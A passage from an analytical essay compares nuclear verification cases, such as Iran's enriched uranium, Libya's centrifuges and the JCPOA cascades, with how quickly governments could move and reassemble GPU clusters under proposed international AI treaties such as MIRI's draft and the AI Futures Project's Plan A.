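At least some of the uranium was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, in central Iran. In February, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent there, but did not give the amount. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the tunnels seemed to have survived the June attacks and that the agency and Western governments believed much of the uranium was intact.

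In the February report, the agency also said it had seen "regular vehicular activity" around the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, if anything. In July 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state news agency that the material was probably still in place. Sputnik's *国际原子能机构认为铀浓缩储备仍在伊朗核设施内* (2026), the Chinese version of the interview, quotes him as saying that satellites had shown no major movement and that some of the sites were sealed off. He added that only an inspection could confirm it.

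Grossi's inference is reasonable but weak. Satellite images would probably show an excavation at a blocked entrance, but they would be much less likely to show 27 cylinders in an ordinary truck, which could have left before the first bombs fell.

### How inspectors lost track of it

The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran on the day the bombing began and had decided to withdraw its inspectors by the end of June. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Until then, inspectors had relied on what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that the material they measured is still where they left it. They keep this record through repeated visits, seals and cameras. If the record is broken, they have to find the material and measure it again.

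The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month. It reminded Iran of this at the end of July 2025, when the check was already overdue. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. The agency then visited only sites that had escaped the bombing. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void in November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution on its program. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement.

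In February 2026, the IAEA asked to see the tunnels at Isfahan. Iran refused, and on February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again. By June the agency could say nothing about the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts". The only site it had inspected that month was the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which is unrelated to the 60 percent uranium.

Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. In June 2026, US officials read out a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). In November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said that Iran would not send "a single atom" of the uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). Eight days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded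 that Iran let inspectors back in and warned that the stockpile remained unverified (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). The one-month check was by then about 16 months late.

Inspectors may eventually return, but former officials interviewed for Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* expect verification to be difficult after such a long gap.

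A large cluster would be harder to lose track of than enriched uranium. Uranium can sit in a tunnel for years without giving off any sign that a satellite can see. So can chips that are switched off, but 100,000 GPUs in training draw about 183 megawatts and have to get rid of that much heat.

### Kilograms and tonnes

The table compares the IAEA's significant quantities and three real stocks with the 100,000 GPUs in the worked example. The racks for those GPUs weigh about 1,890 tonnes, based on the lower of the two published figures.

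| Material, without packaging | Mass | The 100,000-GPU cluster is heavier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One significant quantity of plutonium | 8 kg | 236,000 |
| One significant quantity of HEU (uranium-235 content) | 25 kg | 76,000 |
| Iran's 60 percent uranium, June 2025 | 441 kg | 4,300 |
| Project Sapphire | 2,200 kg | 860 |
| HEU and plutonium in Kazakhstan's BN-350 reactor fuel | 13,000 kg | 145 |

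A four-GPU compute tray from a GB300 rack weighs slightly more than one significant quantity of HEU metal, and the cluster has 25,000 such trays. A complete rack weighs three times as much as all the uranium in Iran's stock enriched to 60 percent.

The BN-350 row comes from a later operation that moved spent fuel across Kazakhstan from a reactor on the Caspian Sea. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia security experts help Kazakhstan safely transport, store Soviet-era bomb materials* says the HEU and plutonium in that fuel were enough for 775 nuclear weapons. That looks like a sum of significant quantities, since 10 tonnes of HEU at 25 kilograms each gives 400 and 3 tonnes of plutonium at 8 kilograms each gives 375. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* says the 1994 material was enough for 25 bombs, and the same method gives 24. These figures help compare stocks but don't predict how many weapons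 a particular state could make.

Comparing a significant quantity with 100,000 GPUs exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a violator might need far fewer chips. The 56 racks that could pass the European Union's threshold in a month weigh about 76 tonnes, still 3,000 times as much as a significant quantity of HEU. Packaging also narrows the gap, but even if the containers had made the Sapphire load ten times heavier, it would have weighed 22 tonnes, slightly more than one truckload of racks.

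One truck could carry Iran's whole stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, whereas the racks needed 116 trucks, so the number of vehicles hardly matters for uranium. At 60 kilometers per hour, the truck could get from Isfahan to almost any part of the country in about a day. Distance therefore gives nuclear inspectors little warning, which helps explain why the IAEA relies on frequent checks. Its goal of detecting diverted highly enriched uranium within one month is close to the time it estimates a state would need to process the material.

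### Harder to move than chips, and easier

Uranium is more dangerous to transport than AI chips. HEU that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive, and the main risk to workers is breathing it in or swallowing it. UF6 is also a chemical hazard because it forms a toxic, corrosive gas in moist air. Spent fuel is much more dangerous, and gives off so much radiation that it has to travel in thick-walled casks many times heavier than the fuel inside.

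HEU also needs more guards than chips do. A thief who stole one truckload of HEU might have enough for several weapons. A truckload of 12 GB300 racks would be worth $48 million at the $4 million each assumed earlier, but the thief would have fewer than 900 GPUs and nowhere obvious to run them. The need for secrecy also makes HEU harder to move. The Sapphire team worked under cover, and according to the after-action report, secure communications were poor and technicians discussed classified matters at their hotel.

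In other respects, uranium is far easier to move than AI chips. It has no connectors to bend or optical fibers to keep clean, and a bumpy road doesn't lower its enrichment. If one of 27 cylinders went missing, the other 26 would be as useful as before. The containers from Kazakhstan didn't have to work together once they reached Oak Ridge, where engineers later diluted the uranium for use as civilian fuel.

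Scattering enriched uranium does little to reduce the danger, because only the quantity matters. If Iran divided its 60 percent stock among ten towns, each town would have about one significant quantity. Dispersal makes more sense for chips, which lose most of their value for frontier training when they are apart. A government that divided 100,000 GPUs among 1,389 towns would leave one rack in each, and a rack by itself would need more than four years to reach the European Union's threshold at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier.

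Enriched uranium also stores better than AI chips. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the Sapphire uranium was still weapons-grade long after the submarine project had ended. Iran's stock, if it survived the bombing, is as enriched today as it was in June 2025. A GPU stored in a tunnel for the same 17 months would still work, but newer chips would have overtaken it, making it less useful to a violator who had hidden it for later.

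### What the uranium still needs

According to Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent is enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, but only if Iran enriches it further. Murphy describes 60 percent as a short step from weapons grade, which is roughly 90 percent. After that step, the uranium would still need the processing that the IAEA allows for in its conversion times.

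To take that short step, Iran would need working centrifuges. The June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iranian officials have said Iran is no longer enriching uranium. But the day before the attacks, Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing started, and have never been inside. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 13 in which the IAEA says it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think it is in the same tunnel network as the uranium. If they are right, Iran might not need a truck to move the cylinders there, and any delay would depend on whether it has a working cascade.

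## Centrifuge cascades: Libya in 2004 and Iran from 2015

Unlike a cylinder of uranium, a centrifuge is useful only after a crew has connected it to many others. When Libya gave up its centrifuges, the United States flew and shipped the equipment across the Atlantic in 2004. Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges under its 2015 nuclear deal, stored most of them in the same plant, and later began installing centrifuges again.

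### Libya's unopened boxes

In December 2003 Libya renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and agreed to let the United States and Britain remove its nuclear equipment. *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014) describes the removal. On the evening of January 25, 2004, a US Air Force C-17 with its insignia painted over landed at a former American base outside Tripoli. American, British and Libyan crews spent almost five hours loading 17 pallets of centrifuge rotors, missile guidance sets, documents and uranium hexafluoride (UF6). The load weighed 55,000 pounds, or 25 tonnes, and reached Tennessee the next day.

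That is about 18 minutes per pallet. A Boeing 777 freighter has 27 pallet positions on its main deck, so loading it at the Tripoli pace would take about eight hours, not the three assumed in the worked example. A practiced crew with commercial loading equipment should load faster than a mixed team working at night and communicating by hand signals.

The US Department of Energy's *Presidential Directed Mission Requiring Authorization of National Security Provisions* records that the head of its nuclear security agency exempted the flight, including four cylinders of UF6, from the department's packaging order. Project Sapphire's technicians, who handled far more dangerous material, had spent 29 days repacking it.

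Most of the equipment went by sea in March. Donald Mahley, who led the American team, had eight days to load 55 truckloads onto a cargo ship, but Libyan drivers delivered only ten in the first three days. He complained to the head of Libyan intelligence, and that night the government closed the roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic. The other 45 loads arrived on time, and two weeks later the ship docked in North Carolina. A government rushing GPU racks to a receiving site could also clear the roads.

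Tobey puts the ship's load at 1,000 tons, but a White House spokesman said 500, according to Arab News (2004). Abraham (2004), in *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham*, said that the January flight had carried less than 5 percent of the total by weight. That implies a total of more than 550 tons, but doesn't show which figure for the ship is right. Centrifuge parts were only some of the load, which also included missiles, their launchers and 38 tons of special steel.

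Almost none of Libya's enrichment equipment had run. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libya had acquired 20 complete older centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. It had also ordered 10,000 newer ones. In January 2004, inspectors found the components for the newer machines still in boxes. Except for two test machines, Libya had received no rotating parts for the newer type. Hart and Kile (2005) write in *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that Libyan scientists worked on three cascades of the older centrifuges but finished only the smallest, which had nine machines.

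So the removal mainly involved shipping, because no one had to dismantle a working plant in Libya or start one up in Tennessee.

Libya's uranium conversion plant is a better guide to what happens after delivery. Libya ordered it in 1984 as a set of portable modules, which began to arrive in 1986 without assembly or operating instructions. Libyan staff assembled most of them in 1998 and tested the plant, without uranium, in early 2002. The nuclear program had lapsed for part of that time, so the delay doesn't measure how hard the assembly was. But Libya also told the IAEA that its engineers had received no practical training in assembling or running centrifuges, and its 10,000 centrifuges might also have gone unassembled for years. A government that seized GPU racks would normally find people on site who had already been running them.

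### From Hall A to Hall B

Iran had a working enrichment industry to dismantle, with about 19,000 centrifuges installed at the time of the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the deal, known as the JCPOA, it accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association's *The Nonproliferation Impact of Iran Nuclear Deal Implementation Day* reports that Iran dismantled over 13,000 centrifuges, leaving 6,104. The plant at Natanz went from more than 16,000 centrifuges to 5,060, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. The other centrifuges left in place were at Fordow.

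The work began on October 18, 2015, and the IAEA confirmed on January 16, 2016, that Iran had done what the deal required. Iran averaged about 145 machines a day over those 90 days. It had good reason to hurry, because sanctions would stay in place until it finished and parliamentary elections were due in February.

In the first four weeks, Iran removed 147 centrifuges a day of its oldest type, the IR-1, but only six a day of the newer IR-2m, according to an analysis reproduced in USIP's *UN* (2015). The analysis suggests that crews may have been handling the IR-2m more carefully, or may have only just started on it.

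Nasralla and Murphy, in *Iran starts dismantling nuclear equipment, UN report says*, quote a diplomat who said that the crews had begun with machines that had never contained UF6, and that machines that had contained it would be "a much more complicated thing". Iran removed roughly 8,500 more centrifuges in the next 62 days, or about 137 a day, so any added difficulty had little apparent effect on the totals.

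Iran moved most of the machines only a short distance. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) says that Iran moved Natanz's surplus centrifuges and UF6 piping to Hall B of the same plant, under continuous monitoring. Iran also moved two 164-machine cascades there from the pilot plant at Natanz.

The deal gave Iran a year to move Fordow's surplus centrifuge equipment about 150 kilometers, a distance a truck could cover in an afternoon. Inspectors confirmed the transfer one day before the deadline, according to *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* (Amano, 2017).

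Iran had to disable one pilot cascade rather than just store it. It removed the rotors and electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes. Filling the pipes with epoxy makes a cascade much harder to restore than locking it in storage does, wherever it is stored.

### The argument over storing machines next door

Critics doubted that storing the centrifuges so close by would hold Iran back. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would break out with only its 5,060 permitted machines and leave some 14,000 others in storage. He wanted the old machines destroyed. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written by someone who had helped draft the American factsheet on the 2013 interim deal, conceded that Iran would use the stored machines. But it argued that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands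 of centrifuges would take considerable time, and that those rushed into service "tend to break in epic fashion".

The Brookings article also objected to destroying the machines, because Iran would then want a factory to replace centrifuges that wore out. A legitimate factory would make secret production harder to spot.

The article's evidence was Iran's own record. Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year. At the faster rate, installing 13,000 would take 26 months. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, claimed that his country could restore its earlier enrichment capacity in 45 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Iran’s Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. To put back the same 13,000 machines in that time, Iran would have to install about 290 a day, twice as fast as it had removed them.

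Published estimates of breakout time depended heavily on which centrifuges Iran was assumed to reinstall. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, in *Implementation Day Report*, gave a range of 7 to 13 months. The low end assumed that Iran would reinstall its IR-2ms. It had only about 1,000 of them, but each was roughly four times as productive as an IR-1. In 2022, when negotiators were trying to revive the deal, Iran had about 1,850 advanced centrifuges that a revived deal would have required it to store. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, estimated that because Iran could reinstall these, its breakout time under a revived deal would be 6.5 months.

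*Coming Up Short*, a blog post, uses a deliberately simple model in which Iran starts under the 2015 limits and reinstalls two cascades a month, each of about 170 IR-1s. Iran takes seven months to accumulate enough low-enriched uranium for one weapon and just under two more to enrich it further. Rearranging the cascades takes additional time, which brings the total closer to a year. Without reinstallation, the first step takes just under eight months. Most of the year is therefore due to how slowly the machines already running enrich uranium, and at two cascades a month, the thousands of machines in Hall B would have saved Iran only about a month.

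### How fast Iran has installed centrifuges since

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. On September 8, 2019, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would reinstall piping in the Natanz pilot plant for two cascades of 164 machines each. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) reports that preparations started the same day. According to DW's *Iran expands uranium enrichment in new breach of nuke deal* (2019), these were the two cascades Iran had removed under the deal, and crews were still installing them in late September. This is the closest recorded case to a true reinstallation. It covered 328 machines and averaged fewer than 20 a day, although the machines only had to be brought back from another building on the same site.

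Iran went much faster at Fordow five years later. On June 9 and 10, 2024, it told inspectors that it would install eight cascades of 174 machines within three to four weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA report* (2024). These were IR-6s, which are nearly six times as productive as the IR-1. By June 11 crews had completed two cascades and were working on four more. Free Malaysia Today's *Iran installs new uranium-enriching centrifuges* (2024) reported that inspectors counted four finished cascades on June 23. Iran had installed all eight by the time of the IAEA's August report, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024).

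The table applies each pace to the 13,000 machines Iran removed. It counts a cascade in the blog post's model as 170 machines.

| | Machines per day | Time for 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, October 2015 to January 2016 | 145 | 90 days |
| Salehi's claim | 290 | 45 days |
| Installation, November 2012 to November 2013 | 16 | 26 months |
| *Coming Up Short*, assumed for the 2015 deal | 11 | 38 months |
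| Two cascades reinstalled in 2019 | under 20 | at least 22 months |
| Fordow's eight cascades, Iran's schedule for 2024 | 50 to 66 | 6 to 9 months |
| *Coming Up Short*, pace observed in 2025 | 34 | 13 months |

None of these installation rates measures how fast crews can work without other constraints. Sanctions and the supply of new machines may have slowed the earlier installations, and Iran often timed its expansions to respond to diplomatic pressure. The 2025 rate could be biased upward, because Iran may have been drawing on a stockpile that it couldn't have replenished as quickly.

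Better centrifuges cut the time Iran would need to replace the removed machines more than faster installation did. If about 1,000 of the removed centrifuges were IR-2ms and the rest IR-1s, about 2,800 IR-6s could replace them all. At the 2025 pace, Iran could install that many in less than three months. That is within a factor of two of Salehi's 45 days, which looked like a bluff when he named it less than a decade earlier. Newer GPUs would shorten a violator's job in the same way.

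An installed cascade can sit idle for months. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Iran started feeding uranium into two of Fordow's eight new cascades only on December 5, 2024, almost six months after inspectors had found the first two complete. The wait was probably political, since Iran had not told the IAEA when it would start them or to what level they would enrich. Still, a count of installed machines can greatly overstate what a plant can do, as the early counts of xAI's GPUs in Memphis did.

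### After the June 2025 strikes

In May 2024 Iran had nearly 7,400 advanced centrifuges installed, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. New cascades at Fordow would have raised that to about 8,800. There is no public count of the centrifuges that survived the attacks.

*Coming Up Short* lists what outsiders would need to know. Iran may have uninstalled centrifuges in storage, but their number and type are unknown. The attacks damaged its centrifuge factories, and outsiders do not know how much Iran has rebuilt, or where. Shortages of raw materials could also slow it. The IAEA has been able to monitor little of Iran's centrifuge manufacturing since 2021, and its earlier monitoring was incomplete. Albright and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that inspectors had counted the rotor tubes Iran declared but could not check whether it had declared them all.

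Iran might not need many machines to finish enriching its stock of 60 percent uranium. In September 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that four advanced cascades could turn part of that stock into enough material for one weapon in about a week. Four cascades contain about 700 machines, which would take three weeks to install at the 2025 pace.

The AI counterpart to that stockpile is a partly trained model kept from before the agreement. A government that had one would need to reassemble fewer chips, or run them for less time, to finish training it.

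*Coming Up Short* estimates that Iran's breakout time would be six to seven months if it gave up all its enriched uranium and every installed centrifuge. This assumes Iran has enough spare centrifuges to install six cascades a month. Breakout would take longer if Iran had no spares and its factories were crippled, but the post warns against basing an agreement on that hope.

### Why a cascade comes apart faster than it goes together

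Iran removed centrifuges about four times as fast as it installed them in 2025 and about nine times as fast as it installed them in 2013. A mistake while assembling a cascade can delay all 170 machines, whereas a mistake while dismantling it usually ruins only one.

Much of the difficulty in moving centrifuges is mechanical. A centrifuge spins faster than sound, so a knock that leaves no mark can still ruin it, and the crew may not find out until the machine is reinstalled and running. A crew that moves thousands of them will probably lose some. Iran has not published how many of its stored machines still worked.

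The piping adds to the work because every joint between the machines has to be leak-tight. One bad joint among hundreds can keep a whole cascade idle while the crew looks for it. Operators also want to test the machines without uranium before they risk running them with it.

Uranium hexafluoride (UF6) left inside used centrifuges slows their removal, but Iran's crews still removed 145 a day.

### A cascade next to a cluster

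Fordow's eight new cascades contained 1,392 centrifuges, which is coincidentally close to the 1,389 racks in the worked example. The table lists the five stages of reassembly for both.

| Stage | Centrifuges | GPU racks |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | Separate each machine from the shared piping; more complicated after use with UF6 | Unplug power and network cables, drain coolant |
| Load | Pack delicate machines and loose piping | Roll out whole racks of 1.5 tonnes |
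| Carry | Libya to the US: a day by air, two weeks by sea | 25 hours for 1,500 km by road |
| Install | 34 machines a day in Iran in 2025 | 24 to 44 racks a day at Colossus 2 |
| Bring up | Leak tests and trial spinning, then one cascade at a time | Fault tests, then one job across the whole cluster |

The installation rates are similar. Iran allowed three to four weeks to install Fordow's 1,392 machines, and installing 1,389 racks in a prepared hall might take three weeks to two months. Neither rate measures labor alone, because Iran had prepared its site in advance and xAI had not.

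On this evidence, the centrifuge is a much better model for a GPU than uranium. Distance matters little for either machine, and the delay depends on how quickly crews can install and test the equipment. Operators can also start both kinds of machine in batches, which shortens the wait for a finished product.

The comparison with centrifuges would mislead a treaty drafter who expected dispersed chips to provide the year or so of warning associated with the 2015 Iran deal. Most of that year was the time Iran would have needed to enrich uranium on old, slow centrifuges. The blog post estimates that storing centrifuges added only a small part of it. Dispersing chips should add even less.

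A factory-built rack travels with most of its connections intact, but a cascade's connections run between machines, so the crew has to remake them on site. A rack also tolerates damage better, because a job can run without a faulty tray, while a centrifuge that breaks at full speed is scrap. Every large data center has people who can install servers, but people who can build a cascade are much harder to find, as Libya's boxed equipment illustrates.

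Bring-up, the work of getting installed machines running, is the exception. Each of Fordow's eight cascades can enrich uranium without the others, so a fault in one doesn't stop the rest, whereas a fault in one part of a large training job can stop the whole job. Joint testing for a job on 100,000 GPUs could take longer than any step in commissioning a single cascade of 174 machines.

Chips are also harder to restore because they need much more electricity. Modern commercial plants use about 50 kilowatt-hours for the amount of separation an IR-1 performs in a year. At that rate, Fordow's eight cascades would draw only about 50 kilowatts, or half a megawatt if Iran's machines were ten times less efficient. The 1,389 racks need 183 megawatts. Iran could put its cascades in a tunnel with a modest power supply, but a government with that many racks needs one of the few sites that can run them.

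The warning at Fordow also came from the site. Iran announced the expansion in November 2022, and the IAEA reported preparations there long before any new centrifuges appeared, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reacting to Censure, Iran Expands Enrichment Activities*. Inspectors therefore had about 19 months to watch the hall, but two days between Iran's notice of the installation and the completion of the first two cascades.

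## Where two treaty proposals would put the chips, and how much delay would matter

Two detailed proposals would limit AI training by controlling chips, in order to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, would gather chips into monitored sites, mostly in the country where they already are. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have the United States and China build their data centers in third countries, where each could easily destroy the other's. Neither proposal relies on distance for delay.

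### MIRI's draft

MIRI published its draft in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow.

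The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would prohibit keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. According to the treaty's notes, 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50 percent efficiency would take a week to reach its lower limit on training compute and two years to reach the upper one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many. A smaller cap would be harder to enforce. According to the notes, sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

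Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into larger data centers and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. According to the notes, governments would probably locate the large sites within days or weeks. Gathering the chips could take longer because the receiving sites might need more capacity, a problem Bitcoin miners also faced when they left China.

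The number of chips to move might be modest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 percent of the computing capacity relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare. In a country with ten million GPUs, the other 1 percent would be 100,000, as many as in the worked example. Trucks could carry them in a few days. If they were GB300s, the receiving sites would need 183 megawatts of spare power capacity, which could take many months to build.

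MIRI's plan would gather chips at monitored sites, giving up whatever delay dispersal might offer. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the threshold of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours. Crossing that threshold would not by itself produce a dangerous model, but a government that wanted to train one would already have its chips installed and connected, so its breakout time would be only the length of the training run. The plan relies instead on inspectors noticing the breach and on other governments being able to stop it. According to the notes, one advantage of gathering the chips is that they are easier to destroy.

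Dispersing the chips would do little to help enforce a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations. About 400 GB300 GPUs could reach it in a month, and they fit in six racks, or half a truckload.

According to the notes, gathering the chips is the only feasible option at present, short of destroying them. By their estimate, two to five years of research could produce reliable ways to monitor chips remotely, and fitting these to existing chips might take another year or two. After that, the chips' location would matter less to inspectors.

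### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario presented as a recommendation, not a forecast (*AI 2040*). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI is as capable as top human experts, and continue toward superintelligence in 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes how the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. His group thinks they could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. The countries would move these to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", and audit each other's. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

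Under the plan, American data centers built after the deal would be in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, next to the United States. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains why. The plan lets computing capacity keep growing so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods, but if the deal broke down, that capacity would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous. The author cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 percent chance that such a deal would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years.

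The proposal is therefore meant to make both sides lose the new data centers if the deal fails. American forces couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, but they could destroy it as they left. According to the proposal, a site much farther from China would carry a greater risk that the two countries would fight over it, that one would seize and hold it, or that neither would bother to destroy it.

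The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. China could therefore try to switch off American data centers before attacking them.

Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips in "cold storage" to fall back on if the deal ended. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80 percent of these reserves, China 8 percent and everyone else 12 percent, which matches their shares before the deal. If "cold storage" means that the racks are disconnected, reassembly matters more for these reserves than for any other part of Plan A.

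### Kilometers and borders

Mongolia's capital is about 8,400 kilometers from Seattle. On the worked example's assumptions, with a freighter for every load, an airlift over that distance would take about 34 hours. Putting the data centers twice as far away would add less than half a day.

The border is a much bigger obstacle. Mongolia's only neighbors are China and Russia, so any truck or aircraft carrying American racks out of the country would have to cross one of them. China could close its roads and airspace, and Russia might do the same. A government's refusal can last far longer than any journey would take. Iran, for example, still refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad.

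A host government could also stop the trucks at the gate or cut off the site's electricity, if it were willing to act and able to resist pressure. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticizes Plan A for treating host countries as conveniences. He expects them to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. Such bargaining would make the deal harder to reach, but a host independent enough to bargain is also more likely to refuse a violator.

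Voters might object to hosting the sites. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadians letting China build thousands of data centers. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard if the economics worked out. *5 Plan A scenarios* considers a variant with all the chips at a single location. That would make monitoring easy, but control of the location would be so valuable that countries would probably struggle to agree on one.

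Even if a border keeps the racks from leaving, they can still run where they are, because Plan A's sites are complete data centers with their own power and cooling. A government that broke the deal would probably start training there at once, and the other side would have to shut down or destroy the site before the training succeeded.

### Could troops protect the data centers?

Forethought doubts that the other side could destroy the chips fast enough. The violator could disrupt its rival's forces and "airdrop troops to physically defend their data centres". It might also have disabled the chips' shutdown mechanism beforehand. Forethought suggests barring each country's military from the area around its data centers and from anywhere near the host country.

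*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues for building close to the rival, which partly answers the point about airborne troops, though the paper doesn't discuss them. Beijing is about 1,200 kilometers from Mongolia's capital. American troops from South Korea would have to fly about 2,000 kilometers, and the direct route crosses North Korea and China. Once there, they would also have to protect the site from missiles. Data centers are large, and their cooling equipment and transformers usually stand outdoors, where one hit could shut down a whole building.

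Troops might still protect a site by making China hesitate. Killing American soldiers would be a much graver step than wrecking an empty building, and the Chinese government might spend days deciding whether to take it.

Forethought worries most about this decision, with or without troops. If China destroyed America's data centers, it could expect to lose its own in return, and it would end up weaker relative to the United States. Under Plan A, in 2040 China would have 20 percent of the world's computing capacity and the United States 35 percent. After both lost their data centers, the reserves in cold storage would leave China with a tenth as much capacity as the United States.

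Forethought's possible remedy is to let AI systems order the strikes without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance for someone to notice a false alarm.

More participants would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's capacity by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

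### A week in Gan's model

How long a government can safely hesitate depends on how quickly the violator's AI would improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable, and then the follower secretly resumes.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader already knows. Learning from the leader closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. As a result, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, although it started only six months behind.

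A program that starts later in the pause needs less time to catch up. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with the square root of that capacity. A program that started one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would take 5.7 months.

Gan then works out how short this time can get before the agreement stops being worthwhile. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each government, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Inspectors discover a violation at random, at an average rate of m per month. If they have w months in which a discovery would still be useful, their chance of making one is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

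m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring at rate m lowers each government's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that value 18.9 months into the pause.

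One week is only about 3 percent of 6.89 months, but a week's delay would still have some value late in the agreement. Interpolating between Gan's catch-up times suggests that the agreement could last about a month longer if the follower had to spend a week reassembling chips before it could resume. A slow response by the leader would shorten the agreement, which would be supportable only until month 14.8 if the leader took a month to restart its own program.

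The 6.89-month figure is illustrative, because Gan found no evidence for how much governments value survival and control. The critical window would be 3.45 months if monitoring cost half as much and 13.8 months if it cost twice as much, in which case the agreement could never start.

Another assumption of the model is that being overtaken is decisive. Yet in Gan's own simulation, a follower that overtakes during a 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, after the leader. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research is much slower.

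More evenly matched rivals would have less time. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. When Gan replaces the milder catastrophe risks chosen for the main example with those from the simulation, cooperation can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### A week in a faster takeoff

A week's delay looks far more important in Forethought's critique, which uses Plan A's own estimates of an intelligence explosion, or takeoff, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve one another. In the scenario, software progress pauses around 2030 while computing capacity grows a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in capacity makes a takeoff about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted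 a year would then last about 15 days, and a week's delay would equal about half of that time.

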